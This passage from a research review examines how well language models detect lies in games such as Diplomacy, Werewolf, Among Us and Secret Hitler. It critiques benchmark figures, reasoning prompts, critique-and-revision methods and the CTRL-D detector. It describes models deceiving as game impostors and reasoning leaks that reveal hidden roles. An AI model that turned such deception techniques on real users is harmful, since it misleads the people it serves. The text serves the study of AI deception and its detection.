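The listeners flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones. If they flagged statements at the same rates given Diplomacy's base rate of lies, their precision would be about 6%. They gave a deceptive statement a higher suspicion score than an honest one only 55–58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

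Other figures in the paper conflict. The abstract says werewolves deceive in 31% of turns, but in a breakdown by role they label 56 of 74 statements (76%) deceptive. A breakdown by type of deception implies an overall rate of 40%. The abstract mentions 7,320 statements from 100 games, but the breakdown by role covers only 324, which would be ten games' worth at the reported average of 32.4 per game. The paper doesn't name the model that played, so readers can't tell which generation of models its results describe.

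Even if the numbers agreed, self-labelling would be a problem because it does not separate lies from caution. Ordinary villagers, who have no secret role to hide, labelled 71% of their statements deceptive, nearly as large a share as the werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions.

Like the private plans in *When Agents Lie*, a model's label may also not reflect what produced the statement. If the same model plays every role, the speaker and listener may agree only because they share an idea of what sounds deceptive. In Werewolf, researchers can avoid much of this problem by checking claims against the cards and the night's actions, as MIDA does.

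### Recognising a werewolf is not detecting a lie

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, asked models to identify werewolves from single utterances. They used 150 Chinese Werewolf games played by twelve language models, and compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. Five other models acted as judges. Each labelled 480 utterances, half from wolves, after seeing two examples of each role taken from the same player model's other games.

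The judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score and GLM-5.3 Flash the highest, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and a large Qwen3 model in between. Without examples, the scores ranged from 52.9% to 60.8%.

These scores measure role recognition, and nobody checked whether the statements were true. A wolf may describe yesterday's vote accurately, and a villager may sincerely accuse the wrong person. A judge who identifies both roles correctly gets a perfect score without having detected a lie.

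The judges may have picked up differences in how the roles talk. Cui and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to distinguish ordinary villagers from special roles such as the Seer, and it was right 89.8% of the time, although both groups are on the same side. A similar classifier separated the wolves' side from everyone else with 85.7% accuracy. Both figures are probably inflated, because utterances from the same game could appear in both training and testing. Even so, a classifier can clearly separate roles that are on the same side.

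An apparent sign of lying can also depend on a single word. Wolves scored higher than villagers on a word list meant to measure emotional intensity, but removing the Chinese word *tai* ("too") from the list made the difference disappear. One wolf had used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence.

A player can also deceive without making false statements. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew. The language models playing impostors relied mainly on equivocation rather than outright lies. A good role detector might identify such a player even though many of the player's messages contain no lie to detect.

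In Werewolf, knowing a player's role helps expose some lies, because a werewolf who claims to be a villager must be lying. This method doesn't work in Diplomacy, which has no secret roles.

### Newer and larger models

The widest comparison of recent models also comes from Among Us. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested 21 models in 1,920 games against copies of themselves, and 20 of those models in another 6,798 games against different models. Before and after each discussion, players estimated the probability that each other player was an impostor. The detection score is one minus the average squared difference between those probabilities and the truth, so a perfect score is 1.

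In games against copies of themselves, crew members' scores ranged from 0.761 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.857 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.836 and GPT-5.4 0.824. Even a player who knows only the number of impostors and suspects everyone equally would score about 0.80. With one impostor among four other players, for example, that player would give each a 25% probability of being the impostor, and the average squared error would be 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The next table compares this baseline, calculated for the start of a game, with the models' average scores.

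| Crew members and impostors | Equal suspicion | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The models did better than a baseline of suspecting players equally when there was one impostor, but no better on average when there were two. The baseline is approximate because it changes as players die, but the comparison shows that an average score near 0.8 can reflect little or no detection.

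The models also had help from the simulator, which compared players' claims about where they had been with its own records and inserted "LIE DETECTED" into the listeners' prompts when a claim was false. The models did not have to detect those lies themselves, so the score measures how well they used the warnings and other evidence to find the impostor.

Detection improved with size in some model families but not in others. Llama's score rose from 0.761 with 3 billion parameters to 0.786 with 8 billion and 0.834 with 70 billion. Qwen3's fell from 0.816 with 4 billion to 0.802 with 8 billion and 0.797 with 32 billion. GPT-5.4 scored below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, which reached 0.845. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher when they reasoned before answering.

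These comparisons are harder to interpret when models play against copies of themselves, because a better model may also be a better liar. In games between different models, Mirakhor found that detection improved with size among models with downloadable weights. The models were not very good liars, since in games against copies, every model's impostors were on average suspected more after a discussion than before it.

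The other tests show no clear progress from one generation of models to the next. In MIDA, GPT-5 mini had a lower lying-F1 than the older GPT-4o mini in both sets of games because it so rarely gave a definite verdict. In Mini-Mafia, the smaller Grok 3 Mini beat Claude Opus 4. Cui and colleagues used some 2026 models as judges, but older models have not taken the same test. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

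### Too suspicious in one game, too cautious in another

In Diplomacy, Llama 3.1 8B flagged far more messages than there were lies, while the models in hidden-role games often flagged too few statements. The table uses the counts or scores from each study to compare how many items each model flagged with how many it should have flagged.

| Test | What the model had to flag | Share flagged | Actual share |
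|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Diplomacy, direct judgment | Lies | 46% | 8% |
| Unnamed model, WOLF | Statements the speaker called deceptive | 53% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Chinese Werewolf, no examples | Wolves' utterances | 10% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Chinese Werewolf, two examples per role | Wolves' utterances | 30% | 50% |

The model that flagged deception too often had the fewest lies to detect, while the models that flagged it too rarely had many more. This suggests that the models estimated poorly how common deception was in the game they were judging.

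The bias does not seem to be a fixed trait of a model either. Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the Diplomacy model, caught no lies in the novices' Werewolf games and labelled about half of the utterances true. The two tasks gave the models different cues, as the Diplomacy prompt included predicted orders, while the MIDA prompt included no predictions and offered "neutral" as a third answer.

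Small changes to the prompt can also affect how often a model makes accusations. Without examples, gpt-oss-120b caught only 35 of 240 wolf utterances and wrongly flagged 13 of 240 villager utterances. With two examples of each role, it caught 99 and wrongly flagged 47. The gap between the two rates grew from 9 to 22 percentage points, so the examples helped the model distinguish wolves from villagers as well as making it flag more utterances overall.

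## Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Like adding examples to the prompt, telling a model to reason step by step can change both how well it separates lies from honest statements and how often it makes accusations. The instruction alone has had little benefit so far. In Werewolf, it helped one model get two more answers right out of 127, and on courtroom testimony it made two small models less accurate. The best result in Diplomacy came from a longer procedure in which one model criticised another's draft. In the game Secret Hitler, a model trained to reason recognised hidden roles better than the model it was built from. None of these tests measured the effect of reasoning alone on the labelled Diplomacy lies.

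### Five procedures called reasoning

Researchers use "reasoning" for several different procedures. A language model writes its answer in order, and each piece of text depends on what comes before it, so its reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first.

| Procedure | What the model does | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | Writes an argument, then a verdict | A chance to combine clues before committing to an answer |
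| Reasons afterwards | Writes a verdict, then an argument for it | Something a person can check, but no change to the verdict |
| Prescribed steps | Works through questions that the researchers chose | Attention to points the model would otherwise skip |
| Revision after feedback | Drafts a verdict, reads criticism and answers again | A second look at missed lies and false alarms |
| Training to reason | Reasons at length without being told to | More practice at working through a problem and catching mistakes |

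None of these procedures can supply a fact that is missing from the input. The Werewolf benchmark MIDA is a good example because Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data and took the test. When Kang and colleagues gave Gemini the players' roles and the record of the night, human checkers agreed with 96.6% of its labels. Without that information, Gemini correctly labelled only 26% of the true and false statements in the novices' games. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first also covers neutral statements and the prompts differed in other ways. But Gemini had the rules of the game both times, so the missing facts are the most likely reason for most of the gap.

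In Diplomacy, the missing fact is the sender's intention. In the earlier worked example, a message that contradicted a forecast of the sender's moves had a 12% chance of being a lie. A model that reasoned perfectly from that evidence would conclude the message was probably honest. If it had to choose one label for each message, it would label no message a lie and have a lying-F1 of zero. Better reasoning can therefore lower a model's score, unless researchers ask for a probability instead of a label.

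Reasoning can help more when the facts are all present but scattered. To work out which army Italy wanted to land in Greece, for example, a reader had to check where Italy's units stood and which of them a fleet could carry. A model that went through the units one by one would be less likely to choose the wrong army. The reasoning models o3 and o3-pro handled crowded boards well in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which suggests they could do this checking. It would help them turn messages into moves, but would help much less with judging whether the sender was sincere.

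### The Diplomacy prompts already asked for reasons

Wongkamjan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two prompts, but both included instructions to reason, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The alignment prompt instructed Llama to "explain the orders first" and to give short reasoning for each predicted move. Llama's low recall with that prompt therefore can't be attributed to comparison or reasoning alone.

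The direct prompt listed the label before the brief explanation, which suggests that Llama gave the label first. But both prompts also told Llama to explain whether each predicted order fitted the messages, so it may have written some of that analysis before giving the label. The two methods flagged messages at very different rates, which could be due to the order of the explanations, the counting rule or the different question.

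Separating these effects would take at least four prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the predicted orders and including or omitting an instruction to reason first. All four would have to ask for the same kind of verdict, because if only some of them had a counting rule, its effect would again be mixed with the others.

### Verdict first or reasons first

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders directly, but not on strategic dialogue. It used transcripts of 121 clips from courtroom trials and 320 videos in which people described someone they liked or disliked, along with 1,600 hotel reviews. About half of each set was deceptive. The speakers who lied in the videos did so at the request of the researchers who made the videos, and the courtroom labels depend on trial outcomes, which can be wrong. None of the material contains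 moves that a reader could compare with a promise.

The test included the same Llama 3.1 8B as in Diplomacy and Google's Gemma 2 9B, another small model from 2024. Both models saw labelled examples before judging each text. The table gives their accuracy; guessing would score about 50%.

| Model and material | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trials | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, interviews | 56.5% | 52.1% |
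| Llama 3.1 8B, reviews | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trials | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, interviews | 53.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reviews | 59.7% | 61.6% |

Reasoning before giving a verdict lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Another experiment in the same paper gives an idea of how large a difference must be to mean much. Miah and colleagues compared a verdict alone with a verdict followed by reasons. Reasons given after a verdict cannot change it, so any difference in accuracy must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Across 18 such comparisons, which also included GPT-4o, accuracy changed by up to 4.8 percentage points and fell in 12.

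By that standard, only the two results for trials stand out, with falls of 7.6 and 9.5 points, or about nine and eleven clips. This is reasonable evidence that reasoning before answering hurt these two models on courtroom testimony, but weak evidence that it does so in general.

The models' stated reasons suggest why more reasoning might not help. They treated detail as a sign of honesty, and vagueness and hesitation as signs of lying. In the interviews, Llama mentioned vagueness in 16 explanations and judged all 16 speakers deceptive, but 11 were telling the truth. Miah and colleagues also checked 86 reviews for which Llama's explanation mentioned the presence or lack of specific detail. Llama called all 67 reviews that lacked detail deceptive and was wrong about 13. It called the other 19 truthful because of their detail and was wrong about seven.

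These cues would be even less reliable in Diplomacy. An honest player may be vague because they have not decided what to do, while a liar needs to describe a believable plan. For example, Russia's promise to move from Moscow to Warsaw with support from Silesia was very specific, but Russia had marked it as a lie.

Velutharambath and colleagues found a similar problem in texts whose writers argued against their own beliefs. When models wrongly judged such a text truthful, they often cited its honest tone, emotion or coherence. They also treated factual plausibility as evidence of honesty, so their reasoning could be careful and still not address whether the writer believed the argument. One model, Mistral, rarely discussed deceptive intent.

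### Prescribed steps in Werewolf

Kang and colleagues designed a procedure called social chain-of-thought for judging statements in Werewolf. The model first describes the speaker's face, body or voice, then infers the speaker's state of mind and aims, and finally gives a verdict with reasons. In the face version, it reports the dominant emotion and what the eyes, eyebrows and mouth are doing. The voice version starts from measurements of pitch, loudness and jitter. The procedure gives the model new information as well as new steps, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

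The researchers also tested ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a method they call theory-of-mind decomposition, which breaks the problem down by what people believe and intend. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini in the novices' games. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on true and false statements | True and false statements correct, of about 127 | Accuracy on neutral statements |
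|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.3% | 39.4% | 50 | 71% |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 65.9% | 40.9% | 52 | 70% |
| Social chain-of-thought, face | 74.3% | 32.3% | 41 | 82% |
| Social chain-of-thought, body | 71.5% | 37.8% | 48 | 78% |
| Social chain-of-thought, voice | 70.7% | 36.2% | 46 | 77% |
| Theory-of-mind decomposition | 44.2% | 12.6% | 16 | 50% |

With social chain-of-thought, overall accuracy rose by 4.4 to 8.0 points, but accuracy on true and false statements fell by 1.6 to 7.1 points. All the improvement came from neutral statements, which make up 84.5% of the total. The simplest explanation is that the extra steps made GPT-4o mini answer "neutral" more often. In the face version, it labelled 41 of the true and false statements correctly, about as many as random guessing would get right.

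The macro-F1, averaged here over the three labels, did rise by about two to three points. But for the other model tested, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, macro-F1 fell by two to three points and accuracy on true and false statements fell by three to six, while overall accuracy rose by less than one.

Ordinary chain-of-thought had almost no effect. It produced two more correct answers out of 127, which could easily be luck, and three fewer correct answers overall. On true and false statements, it did better than every version of social chain-of-thought, although Kang and colleagues describe their own methods as superior to it.

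The comparison may understate how much reasoning can help, because ordinary chain-of-thought was added to a standard prompt that already divided the task into steps. That prompt required the model to check the utterance for six persuasive strategies, such as accusation, defence or declaring an identity, and then to choose a label and justify it.

Theory-of-mind decomposition did worst, although it seems to suit the task best, since the labels depend on what each speaker knew. The model may have made an early mistake about what someone knew and then based its later steps on it. The result shows at least that giving a model sensible steps doesn't guarantee it can carry them out.

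### Criticism and revision in Diplomacy

The largest reported gain comes from the 2023 experiments by Banerjee and colleagues. Their method has three stages:

1. GPT-3 reads a conversation, the board and the orders that the countries submitted, then lists the messages it considers lies and gives reasons.
2. Another model or a human expert criticises GPT-3's answer without seeing the senders' labels.
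3. GPT-4 reads all of this and decides which messages it still considers lies. The prompt says that it may reject the criticism.

The table gives the scores on the 915 test messages. The GPT-4 scores are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage differences in the paper.

| Method | Lying-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.22 | 0.565 |
| Revision after an expert's criticism, average of three experts | 0.20 | 0.57 |
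| Revision after the most helpful expert's criticism | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Revision after GPT-3.5's criticism | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Revision after GPT-4's criticism | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.318 | 0.607 |

With GPT-4 as the critic, lying-F1 was about 0.30, 39% higher than the roughly 0.22 for zero-shot GPT-4. A score of 0.30 still means many errors. If the method caught half of the lies, for example, nearly four in five of its flags would be false alarms.

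Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the content of the criticism mattered. When they replaced it with the words "No feedback.", most of the improvement disappeared, and the result was not significantly different from GPT-3's first answer. Giving each conversation a criticism written for another also lowered the score. A second round of criticism and revision made no significant difference, and the second criticism tended to be less informative than the first.

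These checks show that GPT-4 used the criticism and did not improve merely because it had another turn, but they don't establish that an exchange of arguments was necessary. Shuffled criticism can mislead GPT-4 by directing it to the wrong message numbers. A fairer control would give GPT-4 as much computation without a critic, for example by running it several times and combining its verdicts. Another would tell it only that it may have missed some lies.

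The second control matters because GPT-4's criticism mainly improved recall. GPT-4 tended to point out additional suspicious messages, whereas the human experts concentrated on GPT-3's false alarms. GPT-3 and GPT-4 missed many lies at first, so a critic that looked for more of them could raise the score more.

This also makes the comparison with human experts less surprising. The experts may have understood the game better than GPT-4 but given feedback less useful for this score. The instructions they received may not have helped either, because two of the four printed sample responses do not match the conversations they accompany. One approves the logic of calling "Message 14" a lie in a conversation with only two messages.

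The gain is less certain than the error bars suggest, because the researchers measured it on a single game with few lies, the same one used for the zero-shot scores, and generated each criticism only once.

### A correct verdict from a bad argument

This scoring can hide weak reasoning, as the conversation between France and England in spring 1902 shows. France lied to England about an offer from Germany to send its fleet to the North Sea if France left Munich. GPT-3 missed the lie, and GPT-4 suspected it only because the fleet had tried to enter Belgium instead. Inferring France's lie from Germany's move is plausible but inconclusive, because Germany could have made the offer without meaning it.

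The offer was also conditional. Two messages later, France asked England how it might keep Munich. If France stayed there, Germany had no reason to send its fleet to the North Sea, even if the offer had been sincere. Germany's move to Belgium was therefore to be expected whether or not France had told the truth.

GPT-4 was nevertheless right that the message was a lie. If it kept this suspicion in the final stage, the scoring program would count the answer as correct, just as it would if the reasoning were sound. But a player who relied on the explanation as England might learn to distrust France whenever Germany's moves differed from France's report, and would then blame France for Germany's lies and changes of plan.

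GPT-4 also repeated GPT-3's mistaken claim that France was deceiving England with its joking message about Silesia. England clearly understood the joke, since it replied, "Oh no! If only there were an army in Munich willing to help out!"

In another commentary, printed in the instructions for the experts, the AI confused uncertainty with dishonesty. France had told Italy that the alliance between Austria and Turkey was "rock solid" and would probably last. The AI called this a lie because nobody could know whether the alliance would last the whole game. But a player can sincerely make a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

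### Reasoning in Secret Hitler

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) tested both an instruction to reason and models trained to reason. The game was the five-player version of Secret Hitler, in which three players are liberals, one is a fascist and one is Hitler. The fascist and Hitler know each other's roles, while each liberal knows only their own. In each round the players elect a president and a chancellor, who secretly discard two of three policy cards and enact the third. Either can then lie about which cards they had.

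Bauer ran Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, with and without an instruction to reason before each action. The model won 44.7% of its games with the instruction and 55.8% without it. Its win rate fell most when it played the fascist, from 55.2% to 31.9%. With the instruction, it won 39.0% of its games as a liberal, down from 46.8%.

Winning depends on much more than detecting lies. A liberal also has to vote well and choose good policies, and a fascist has to deceive. The sample may also be small, since Bauer reports more than 100 games for each setting and Llama would have been the fascist in only about one in five. If there were close to 100 games, luck could explain even the fall of 23 points.

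Two other measures are more relevant to detection. After each round, Bauer privately asked the model which role each of the other players held. Llama was right 43.1% of the time without the instruction to reason and 43.0% with it. Bauer also used a formula to estimate which side was ahead before and after each action. When Llama played as a liberal, the average benefit of its actions was the same with and without the instruction. These results suggest that the instruction neither helped nor harmed Llama's ability to recognise its opponents. However, the instruction applied to actions, so Llama may not have reasoned immediately before answering the questions about roles.

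Training made a clearer difference. The comparison included R1 Distill 70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of reasoning from a larger model. In the main experiment, both models were told to reason and had a memory of their earlier thoughts. The table shows how often each model, playing as a liberal, correctly identified the other players' roles. The figures for Hitler in the first two rows are calculated from the others.

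| Model and setting | Liberals | Fascist | Hitler | Average of the three roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added techniques | 56.4% | 57.5% | about 2% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason | 55.0% | 59.6% | about 2% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason, with memory | 46.8% | 45.8% | 5.5% | 33% |
| R1 Distill 70B, told to reason, with memory | 40.1% | 61.2% | 36.1% | 46% |

Bauer compares the models by overall accuracy. In the same setting, R1 Distill scored 44.3% and Llama scored 36.2%, and Bauer gives 37.5% as the score for random guessing. This measure has the same weakness as accuracy in Diplomacy. Two of the four other players a liberal faces are also liberals, so a liberal who called everyone a liberal would be right half the time and beat both models.

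The average of the three roles avoids this problem, since guessing without information and always naming a role would score 33%. R1 Distill scored 46%, clearly better than guessing and also better than Llama without added techniques. Most of its advantage over Llama came from identifying Hitler, which Llama hardly ever did. R1 Distill recognised fewer liberals than Llama, perhaps because it was quicker to suspect people. The models could also answer "unknown", which counted as wrong, so some of the difference may come from how willing each was to name a role.

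This is the closest available comparison between a model and a version of it trained to reason, but it tests role recognition. The four opponents were programs that chose their moves according to how trustworthy the other players had seemed, and a language model wrote their messages. A model could therefore infer much about roles from votes and policies without judging whether anyone was lying.

Reasoning could also harm a player with something to hide. Parts of the private reasoning of R1 Distill and Qwen 3 32B occasionally appeared in their public messages, sometimes because the reasoning was too long and the program cut it off. An opponent who read such a message would learn the speaker's role without having to detect a lie. These leaks are a fault in how the system handled the models' output, but they would raise detection scores in games where reasoning models play each other.

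### Do reasoning models suspect more or believe more?

R1 Distill seems to have been more suspicious than Llama, but other reasoning models have leaned toward less suspicion. GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, was among the models that answered "neutral" too often in MIDA. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 answered "neutral" so rarely that it labelled 57% of the true and false statements correctly but only 39% of all statements.

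These models differ in size, developer and general training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training to reason. They do show that reasoning models do not share a single bias that a researcher could correct for in advance. The available answers also matter, because a cautious model can answer "neutral" in MIDA but would have to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive" in Diplomacy.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Mirakhor's Among Us games, where three recent models identified impostors slightly better when they reasoned before answering. But the simulator pointed out some of the false claims, so reasoning may only have helped the models combine these warnings with other evidence, which is easier than spotting the lies themselves.

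### Reasoning or rationalisation

A model that explains its verdict convincingly may have reasoned its way to it, or it may have formed a first impression and then defended it. The second possibility is easier to suspect when the explanation comes after the verdict. Miah and colleagues print two of Llama's responses to the same courtroom testimony, in which a woman says she does not remember something and then describes trying to phone a colleague. When Llama reasoned first, it listed clues on both sides and noted that the timeline might support her, then judged her deceptive. When it gave the verdict first, it mentioned only signs of deception.

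Miah and colleagues prefer the second kind of explanation because it is easier to connect with the verdict. But a one-sided defence of a guess would look the same, so the clear connection does not show that the cited clues led to the verdict. A player who read the explanation could become more confident than the evidence justifies.

Rationalisation cannot explain all of the results, though, because in some cases the written text did affect the verdict. Reasoning first lowered accuracy on trials by up to 9.5 points, but verdicts would not have changed if the reasoning had only justified a fixed impression. GPT-4 also changed its answers in response to criticism, and the changes depended on the content of the criticism.

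Written reasoning can influence a model's verdict and make it less accurate. A model that treats hesitation as a sign of lying will do so more consistently if it has to list the signs of hesitation first. Criticism from a second model will help only if that model relies on different clues, and GPT-4 sometimes relied on the same false clue as GPT-3. This explanation fits the evidence better than either the view that reasoning generally helps or the view that it has no effect on the verdict. It also predicts that reasoning should help most when the input contains facts that settle the question, such as a claim that conflicts with a known card.

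*Think Before You Lie* (2026), a related study, offers a way to test this. It examined whether models choose to be honest, not whether they can recognise lies. Models chose the honest option more often when they had to reason first, and longer reasoning tended to increase honesty further. The researchers then removed the end of the reasoning, which revealed the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the decision from the rest.

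Researchers could do the same with lie detection by recording a model's immediate verdict on each Diplomacy message, then letting it reason and seeing which verdicts changed. If a second model could predict the final verdict at least as well from the immediate verdict as from the reasoning, the reasoning probably added little. If the reasoning did change verdicts, researchers could use the senders' labels to check whether it corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

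## Methods that add game values, memory or logical constraints

Reasoning cannot supply facts that are missing from the input, so researchers have tried adding estimates of what each move is worth, a memory of what each player knows, or a program that works out which claims can be true together. The best results on the Diplomacy lies come from CTRL-D, a detector that uses game values. It flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, but it missed 61 of the 80 lies. Unlike the prompted models, CTRL-D was also trained on labelled lies, so its lead may not be due to the game values. In Werewolf, adding a memory of what players know improved results slightly. In Avalon, a logic program identified hidden roles far better than prompting did.

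### What an offer is worth to each side

Alignment judgment checks a player's promises against a forecast of that player's moves. CTRL-D, which Wongkamjan and colleagues designed, estimates whether an offer is too good to be true. It works in four steps:

1. A parser turns the message into a proposal in logical form, with the orders the sender wants from the receiver and the orders the sender promises in return.
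2. The method considers other orders that the two players might give.
3. CICERO's value function, a learned estimate of how well a player will do if given orders are played, scores several combinations of these orders.
4. A small neural network takes three differences between the scores, together with a numerical summary of the message's text, and outputs the probability that the message is a lie.

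In the formulas, *i* is the receiver and *j* is the sender. The sender asks the receiver to play the orders *â*ᵢ and promises to play *â*ⱼ. Without the message, the receiver would play *a*ᵢ, which comes from CICERO's policy. The sender might betray the receiver by playing *a*ⱼ. A combination of orders is worth *u*ᵢ to the receiver and *u*ⱼ to the sender.

- **Bait** = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ). This is what the receiver gains by accepting the offer if the sender keeps the promise.
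- **Switch** = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ). This is what the receiver loses if they accept and the sender betrays them.
- **Edge** = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ). This is what a treacherous sender gains if the receiver accepts.

In the paper's example, Austria tells its ally Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia, and asks Italy to support the Austrian unit there. Austria really wants to take Trieste, where Italy has a unit. The paper gives a bait of 0.054, a switch of 0.102 and an edge of 0.011, but not the values used to calculate them. The values in this table are invented to produce the same differences.

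| Italy's order | Austria's order | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Serbia | Hold in Serbia, as promised | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Attack Vienna | Hold in Serbia, as promised | 0.146 | not needed |
| Support Serbia | Attack Trieste | 0.098 | 0.120 |
| Attack Vienna | Attack Trieste | not needed | 0.109 |

Bait is 0.200 − 0.146 = 0.054, switch is 0.200 − 0.098 = 0.102, and edge is 0.120 − 0.109 = 0.011. All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to Italy, trusting Austria is risky, and Austria's attack works better if Italy trusts it.

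None of the three numbers measures whether Austria would do better by breaking its word than by keeping it. On their project page, Wongkamjan and colleagues describe edge as the deceiver's benefit from betrayal, but the formula assumes the betrayal and compares a trusting Italy with a wary one. If keeping the promise were worth 0.150 to Austria instead of 0.100, Austria would prefer to be honest, but bait, switch and edge would stay the same. The method could partly make up for this by considering only betrayals that CICERO would play, but the paper does not explain how the method chooses them.

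Honest offers can also have a high bait and switch, because useful cooperation tends to benefit the receiver and leave them exposed. This may be why simple rules based on the three numbers worked badly. When the researchers flagged every message whose bait, switch and edge all exceeded set thresholds, precision was 14% and recall was 43%. A weighted sum of the three had a precision of 25% and a recall of 21%. (These preliminary tests must have used different messages from the main test, since neither recall is possible with 80 lies. Both would fit a set of 14 or 28.)

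The final version therefore uses a trained network to decide. BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, turns the message into 768 numbers, and the network combines them with bait, switch and edge. The researchers trained it on 344 messages in which experts had annotated the negotiations, and on another 1,500 that the parser had processed. The annotated messages contained 59 lies but only 28 proposals.

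### Nineteen lies in twenty flags

On the same 1,000 messages that Llama 3.1 8B judged, CTRL-D had a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 23.8%. It therefore flagged 20 messages, which included 19 of the 80 lies in the set. The 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 76% to 99%. Three more false alarms would have lowered the precision to 83%.

Even the bottom of that range is far above anything Llama achieved. Caution alone does not explain the difference, since alignment judgment was also cautious, yet only five of the 34 messages it flagged were lies. The high share of lies in the test set does not explain it either. If 5% of messages were lies, as in ordinary play, and CTRL-D flagged lies and honest messages at the same rates as in the test set, about 92% of its flags would still be right.

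A player could take a warning from CTRL-D seriously but could not assume that an unflagged message was true. Of the 980 messages it did not flag, 61 (6.2%) were lies, only slightly below the 8% in the whole set.

Comparisons with the other detectors are less exact. The human scores that Wongkamjan and colleagues list beside CTRL-D's match those from the 207 lies in the two held-out games, so people and CTRL-D did not judge the same set of messages. Their preprint also gives two figures for the precision of the older LSTM network, 0.104 in the text and 0.263 in the table. The table is probably right, because only 0.263 fits the recall and lying-F1 printed next to it, and 0.104 does not appear in the published version. CTRL-D's precision is far higher than either figure.

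On Meta's larger collection of online games, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the flags. If 5% of all messages in the collection were deceptive, CTRL-D would have caught about a fifth of them, close to its recall on the labelled games. This is useful evidence that the method works on players it has not seen. But the 72.7% measures how many flagged messages were broken promises, not how many were lies, and it may be based on very few messages, since 8 correct flags out of 11 would give the same figure.

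### Did the game values make the difference?

CTRL-D had two advantages over Llama: it used CICERO's value function, and it had trained on labelled lies from the same collection of games. Training the same network on the text alone could separate their effects, but neither the preprint nor the published paper reports such a test.

Other experiments suggest that the text matters a great deal. Wongkamjan and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, and left the rest of CTRL-D unchanged. Recall rose to 0.413 and precision fell to 0.767, which is consistent with 33 lies caught and ten false alarms. Improving how the system processes text thus caught 14 more lies, while correcting the logical forms by hand had caught only five more.

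Some evidence also suggests that the game values helped. The LSTM was also trained on labelled lies, but it did much worse than CTRL-D. Kuwar and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled lies, combining BERT's summary of the text with features such as pronoun use and the balance of power between the players. Its macro-F1 was 0.60, while CTRL-D's counts imply about 0.67. However, the systems differ in design and training, and their test messages may differ too, so the gap could have other causes.

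The researchers also limited the test to messages that explicitly proposed moves, so that CTRL-D could always calculate bait, switch and edge. Recall was higher, at 0.413, and precision was 0.868, but the higher recall may come from an easier set of messages rather than from the game values. The only whole numbers that fit these scores are 33 of 80 lies detected, with five false alarms. At least 41 of the 80 lies in the original test had no logical form, so the two tests cannot have used the same 80 lies.

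The training and test messages may also have come from the same games. The researchers drew the test messages from "the rest of the dataset" and do not mention keeping whole games apart. If messages from one conversation appeared in both sets, the network could have learned how a particular player writes when lying. The result on Meta's games, which had other players, suggests that this was not the whole explanation.

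### Llama with game values or step-by-step instructions

Wongkamjan and colleagues also gave Llama the bait, switch and edge values. In a separate test, they added "step-by-step" to the alignment prompt, which is a rare direct trial of chain-of-thought prompting on labelled Diplomacy lies. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Messages flagged | Lies caught | Precision | Recall | Lying-F1 |
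|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment judgment | 34 | 5 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Alignment judgment, "step-by-step" | about 245 | 23 | 0.094 | 0.288 | 0.141 |
| Llama with bait, switch and edge | about 568 | 46 | 0.081 | 0.575 | 0.142 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 80 | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.148 |
| CTRL-D | 20 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |

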